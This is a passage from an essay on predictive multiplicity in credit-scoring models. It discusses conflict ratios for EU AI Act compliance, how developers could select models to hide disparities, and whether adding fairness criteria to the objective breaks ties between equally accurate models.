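### Disclosing the disagreement

A bank can also keep one model and report how many others would have decided differently. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, argue that this would help companies comply with the European Union's AI Act. The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to document accuracy, including "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons". An overall accuracy of 80 per cent says little about one person, so they propose a conflict ratio.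 If *n*₀ models in a Rashomon set predict repayment for an applicant and *n*₁ predict default, her ratio is

*c* = min(*n*₀, *n*₁) / (*n*₀ + *n*₁)

The ratio is 0 if the models are unanimous and 0.5 if they split evenly. If 200 of 500 models would refuse her, it is 0.4. Developers would supply a tool that computes the ratio for any new case, and the organisations using the system would refer cases with high ratios to a person.

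The legal argument is weaker than the practical one. The Act's full phrase is "specific persons or groups of persons", so a developer could plausibly comply by reporting accuracy for groups. Frohnapfel and colleagues present their tool as one possible way to comply, and they acknowledge that the technical standards for measuring accuracy were still unfinished.

Their experiments show that the tool need not take much computation. In one, half of the cases in an artificial dataset had evenly mixed labels, so good models should disagree about them. When 10,000 decision trees were trained on a single sample, they missed much of this conflict. A set of just 200 trees, each trained on a different random resample, revealed most of it. On the COMPAS records, 500 varied trees gave an ambiguity rate of 48 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for the more than two million trees that TreeFARMS found.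 A small set of models seems to be enough if the developer varies the training data as well as the settings.

They checked this against a complete Rashomon set only for small decision trees, and in some experiments they used a very wide tolerance. On census data about employment, the best tree was 77.6 per cent accurate, and they accepted any tree within ten percentage points of that. This allowed trees with an accuracy of about 68 per cent, which few banks would consider equally good.

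The ratio is also easy to misread. If half of the models put an applicant's risk at 19 per cent and half at 21, her ratio is 0.5, the highest possible, even though the models almost agree. Reporting the range of estimates would be more useful to her.

Defenders of the usual practice object that disclosure shifts work onto people poorly placed to do it. A loan officer who sees "0.4" has to decide what it means, and an applicant who learns that 300 of 500 models would have approved her has a new reason to complain but no way to change the decision. This objection is strong if the bank discloses only the number, but much weaker if the bank links the number to an action, such as a second review when it exceeds 0.3.

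### Freedom to choose as an invitation to cheat

Another objection is that a developer with 1,000 acceptable models can pick whichever one makes the company look good. Black and colleagues, themselves among the critics, describe two credit-scoring models with identical predictions, one of which appears to decide by gender and the other by income and tax payments. A lender that wanted to keep a disparity could deploy the second and defend it by citing those inputs. The critics therefore want meta-rules to set conditions on a model's results as well as its inputs.

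Even an honest search for the model with the smallest gap in approval rates between two groups can mislead. With 500 applicants from each group and approval rates near 70 per cent, the standard error of the gap is about 2.9 percentage points. If the model with the smallest gap is chosen from 200, its gap will probably be larger on new applicants, just as the best of 200 validation scores tends to overstate performance on new data. Globus-Harris and Garg note in *Reimagining Meaningful Model Multiplicity* that searching a Rashomon set takes substantial resources and does not easily yield guarantees about new cases.

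A bank can limit both problems by writing down its criteria before it sees the candidate models and by measuring the chosen model's gap on new data. Choosing the top scorer without disclosing the other models is not a safeguard, because a developer can train a thousand models privately, publish one and call it the most accurate.

### Putting the extra criterion into the objective

Defenders of a single best model reply that if the bank cares about the gap between groups, it should have included that gap in its objective from the start. "Best" would then mean best by the full objective. On this view, the models seemed equally good only because the objective was incomplete.

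To see whether this restores a single best model, suppose the bank scores 1,000 applicants, 500 from each of two groups, and considers three minimum scores for a loan.

| Minimum score | Accuracy | Gap between the groups' approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80.0% | 5 points |
| 50 | 82.5% | 12 points |
| 60 | 80.0% | 5 points |

A minimum score of 50 is the single most accurate rule. If the bank also requires a gap of no more than 5 points, that rule is ruled out and two others tie for first place. These two rules disagree about everyone with a score between 40 and 60, which could easily be 350 people. *Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness* proves that fairness conditions can increase the number of acceptable classifiers, even when each classifier is just a cut-off on one input and the most accurate one is unique.

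Instead of using the condition, the bank could subtract a fixed fraction of a point of accuracy for each point of the gap. The minimum of 50 then scores highest if the fraction is below about 0.36, but not if it is above. The minimums of 40 and 60 tie whatever the fraction is. The bank's penalties for the two kinds of error would probably break that tie, since the lower minimum lets in many more defaulters. So the defenders are right that a fuller objective can break ties, and a meta-rule is a way of writing such an objective.

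But no objective of this type can break every tie. Two models might differ only in their decisions on two applicants from the same group, both of whom would repay. One model approves the first applicant and refuses the second, and the other does the reverse. The models have the same accuracy, penalties and gap, and they would tie on any other measure computed from totals for each group.

Adding a last clause to the objective, such as "if models still tie, use the one with the lowest random seed", would always select one model. The bank could then truthfully call that model the best by its stated objective, but the applicant would have been refused a loan because of a number that has nothing to do with her. At most, the bank could tell her that it fixed the rule before anyone knew whom it would favour, and it could say the same about drawing lots.
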